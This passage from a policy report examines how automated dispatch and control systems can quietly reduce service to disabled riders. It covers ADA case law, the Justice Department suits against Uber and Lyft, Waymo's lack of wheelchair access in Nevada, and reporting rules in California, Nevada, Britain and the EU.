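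Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee is a good way to pay the software vendor, because the vendor's engineers choose what the software optimises. But it gives the vendor less reason to look for waste.

If the operator does pay a vendor based on savings, it should count only savings made at the same level of service. In the Indiana house, a vendor paid on the learned controller's unadjusted saving would have earned 2.6 times as much as one paid on the saving adjusted for colder rooms.

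These terms work only if the operator has evidence that the vendor doesn't control. The operator should own the raw records, including records of people who asked for a service and didn't get it, and should receive them in a format that another system can read. It also needs a log of changes to settings, kept where the vendor can't edit it. In Louisville, a planning spreadsheet happened to preserve the changed boarding times; otherwise the auditors would have had to rely on people's memories.

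The right to an independent audit should let the operator choose the auditor and publish the results. Vendors may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. That is a fair concern about source code, but an auditor can learn a lot without reading any code, by feeding the controller made-up data for a few hundred mornings and recording the departure times it sets for the bus.

### What American disability law requires of ride-hailing firms

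When an operator doesn't respond to a decline, riders need someone else who can compel it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (10 April 2026), a legal note for Congress, explains what the Act (ADA) can do. Uber and Lyft have argued that Title III's rules for private transport don't cover them because they are technology companies. Courts have largely disagreed, partly because Uber controls prices, service areas and driver standards.

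Under those rules, a firm may not refuse riders because of a disability, charge them extra for it, or refuse to carry a service animal or stow a folding wheelchair. It also may not impose unnecessary criteria that tend to screen out disabled people. Dispatch software that avoided riders with long boarding times might violate this ban, though the note describes no such case. The firm must make "reasonable modifications" to its policies unless doing so would fundamentally alter the service.

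The ADA doesn't require any company to buy accessible cars, and this matters most to people who can't leave their wheelchairs to travel. The Congressional Research Service found three cases about accessible vehicles that went to trial, and the ride-hailing firms won all three. The courts held that the plaintiffs' proposals were unlikely to produce a meaningful service, or would cost too much for the benefit. One court also refused to make Lyft try changes one at a time to see what worked, because plaintiffs must propose "concrete" modifications.

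That ruling is a serious obstacle for riders when software makes the decisions. Operators test several settings to find out which one protects riders, and riders can't run those tests themselves. An order to keep experimenting would have no obvious end, which supports the court's position. But the ruling leaves the law better suited to removing a rule that riders can identify, such as a fee, than to making a company search for a better rule.

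### The federal suits against Uber and Lyft

The Justice Department filed its current case against Uber on 11 September 2025, seeking $125 million for people who had already complained of discrimination. It alleges that drivers routinely refuse riders with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that Uber charges some of the refused riders cancellation fees. Insurance Journal's *Uber Sued by DOJ Over Passenger Disability Discrimination* (2025) reports that Uber disagreed with the allegations and said it had a "zero-tolerance policy for confirmed service denials".

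The government's case against Uber is weak evidence about automated control because most of the alleged harm comes from drivers' choices. The allegations about fees and refunds are more relevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government alleges that Uber capped credits for some riders who asked for them too often, even though disabled riders report frequent refusals. Such a cap may be meant to stop fraud, but it first cuts off the riders who are refused most often. An operator that wants to limit false claims could check them against trip records instead.

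On 5 March 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Uber's request to dismiss the case. Its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) holds that the experiences of 17 riders, if true, are enough to suggest a pattern of discrimination. It also holds that the government has alleged that Uber controls its drivers enough to be potentially liable for what they do. The judge has not decided whether Uber discriminated.

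The docket of the U.S. Department of Justice case shows that the two sides met for nearly eight hours on 11 August 2026 without settling. The court has scheduled a jury trial for 15 February 2028, 29 months after the government sued.

On 9 November 2026 the Justice Department brought a similar case against Lyft, seeking $53 million (Justice Department, 2026). Lyft told reporters that it disagreed with the allegations and that drivers who break its accessibility policies can permanently lose their accounts (ABC News, *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities*, 2026).

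Lyft had already settled with the government in 2020 over folding wheelchairs, agreeing to train drivers and to report on its compliance for three years. Uber had a monitored settlement with blind riders from 2016 to 2020. The riders then asked for more monitoring because drivers were still turning them away. The court refused, finding that Uber had substantially complied and had reduced incidents, "albeit only slightly". If the new allegations are true, neither agreement fixed the problem for long. A future settlement could continue monitoring until unannounced testers find that refusals have fallen below an agreed rate, rather than ending it on a set date.

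### Waymo's wheelchair access in Nevada

In *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026), disabled people interviewed in London pointed out that driverless cars remove drivers who refuse guide dogs, but also those who put out ramps. In Nevada, the dispute is about whether some passengers can get into the car at all.

On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved Waymo's application to run up to 1,000 driverless cars in the Las Vegas area in the first year. Six days later, Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York, petitioned the authority to halt the launch. Corbin Girnus (2026) reports in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* that Brickl's powered wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and doesn't fold, so neither Brickl nor the chair can travel in a Waymo.

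The authority replied that only a party to the application could challenge the decision before the authority itself, and that anyone else had to go to court. Fitzgerald (2026) disputes this in *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims*, arguing that state law allows petitions within 15 days. Brickl said that emergency litigation in another state was unrealistic for someone with Brickl's disabilities.

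Waymo said it would "comply with applicable Nevada accessibility requirements" and was considering how to go beyond them, but it didn't tell Corbin Girnus its plan. In July, a company spokesperson had told a committee in Washington, DC, that Waymo could not find a fully wheelchair-accessible electric vehicle that suited its technology. The service opened in Las Vegas on 14 September, according to Zoltek (2026) in *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas*.

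Companies may not have to do much to comply. Fitzgerald describes Nevada law as requiring accessible vehicles on request, but the Nevada Legislature's *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies* (2026), the statute itself, requires less. A company must let passengers indicate that they need an accessible vehicle. If it can't supply one, it must direct them to an accessible alternative "if available". The statute sets no maximum wait or price for that alternative. The authority can fine a company or suspend its permit only for a wilful violation that endangers public safety, and failing to provide a wheelchair-accessible ride might not meet that standard.

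Safety regulators can act much faster. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways until the company proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Focal News, *California DMV Grounds Waymo Freeway Rides as Robotaxis Multiply in Southern Nevada*, 2026).

The wheelchair problem in Nevada comes from the vehicle, not from a controller's decisions. Brickl also fears a slower loss, in which driverless cars take passengers from taxis and buses until their accessible services shrink. This is plausible, but the service opened in September, too recently to provide evidence of it. To detect such a loss, somebody would have to track the number of accessible vehicles across the city and how long people wait for them. No single company has a reason to do that.

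### What driverless services must report

California collects the most useful figures. The CPUC, the state's public utilities commission, requires companies that run commercial driverless services to report every quarter:

- how many wheelchair-accessible vehicles they have
- how many accessible rides people requested
- how many requests failed because no accessible vehicle was available
- how many accessible rides they completed
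- how many complaints they received, by type

If the figures are public, anyone can calculate the failure rate by dividing failed requests by total requests. Platform Aeronaut's independent tracker, *Reported vehicle IDs*, warns that companies' filings may have individual fields or whole tables blacked out while the commission considers confidentiality claims. The rules may also change. In September 2026, a commissioner proposed a new decision on driverless passenger services, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

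Nevada's statute requires companies to keep trip and complaint records for three years, but the authority can inspect them only when investigating complaints and cannot publish them. A gradual rise in unmet requests could therefore go unnoticed unless enough people complained.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for automated passenger services. Permit holders must publish reports on their services, including the steps they take for older and disabled passengers. This is weaker than requiring a count of unmet requests, because a company can describe its staff training without revealing how many people it turned away. Much depends on the permits' detailed conditions, and Giles reported in early September 2026 that Transport for London had not yet published its guidance for applicants. Uber's first 15 autonomous cars in London were running under ordinary private hire licences,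 with a safety driver in the front seat.

The European Union's AI Act probably applies to few of the controllers that cause quiet declines. A rule written entirely by people, such as a two-minute boarding limit, doesn't count as an AI system under the Act. The Act's "high-risk" category includes safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying heating, and systems that allocate work according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. Some traffic-signal and ride-dispatch software could qualify, but software that holds buses at stops or sets an office temperature probably wouldn't.

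The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so an operator needs to check which date is in force. The duties include keeping automatic logs and giving a person a way to stop the system. Both would help after an alarm, but neither sets a minimum standard for boarding or waiting.

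### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that each rider sees only their own bad trips. Courts are slow, and regulators who rely on complaints miss the people who have given up. Firms also seem to respond to outside rules. The Congressional Research Service, citing litigation records, reports that Uber and Lyft have offered wheelchair-accessible rides mostly where local rules required or rewarded them, or where a partner subsidised them.

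The cost of counting depends on the service. An app that takes bookings already records every request, so a quarterly count is cheap. Passengers don't book ordinary buses, so an operator would need observers or video to count the people left behind. A small operator can't justify paying for testers on the scale that Los Angeles does, but a regional authority could send the same testers to several operators. Small counts also create a privacy problem, because a quarterly figure for a village route may describe one identifiable person. The authority could combine several routes or quarters before publishing.

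California has shown how a reporting formula can go wrong. Ride-hailing firms in the state pay a fee on each trip into a fund for wheelchair-accessible service, and they can keep some of the money if they spend it on that service and meet response-time benchmarks. Streetsblog California's *California Seeks to Improve Wheelchair Service on Uber, Lyft* (2021) reports that Uber applied to keep about $843,000 in 2020. The scheme was still running in August 2026, when Uber filed its second-quarter claim in *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026).

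The dispute is over which trips to count. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* (2022) explains that the state law refers to response times for 80% of accessible trips *requested*. The commission's test for exempting a firm used 80% of trips *completed*. Suppose people request 100 accessible rides, the firm completes 60, and 50 of those arrive in time. The firm meets the response time on 83% of completed trips (50 ÷ 60) but only 50% of requested trips. It could also raise its score on completed trips by refusing the requests hardest to reach on time.

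It makes sense to count only completed trips as successes, because a driver who accepts a ride and never arrives hasn't served anyone. But the total should also include failed trips.

The case for compulsory reporting is strong for a few counts that operators already hold, especially requests and unmet requests for each group of users. It is much weaker for a broad index of service quality, which would cost more to compile and give operators more ways to raise the score without improving the service. Even the simple counts need an outside check, because a firm can lower the number of recorded requests by hiding the accessible option in its app. The regulator should therefore also send wheelchair users to book rides and compare their results with the firm's report.
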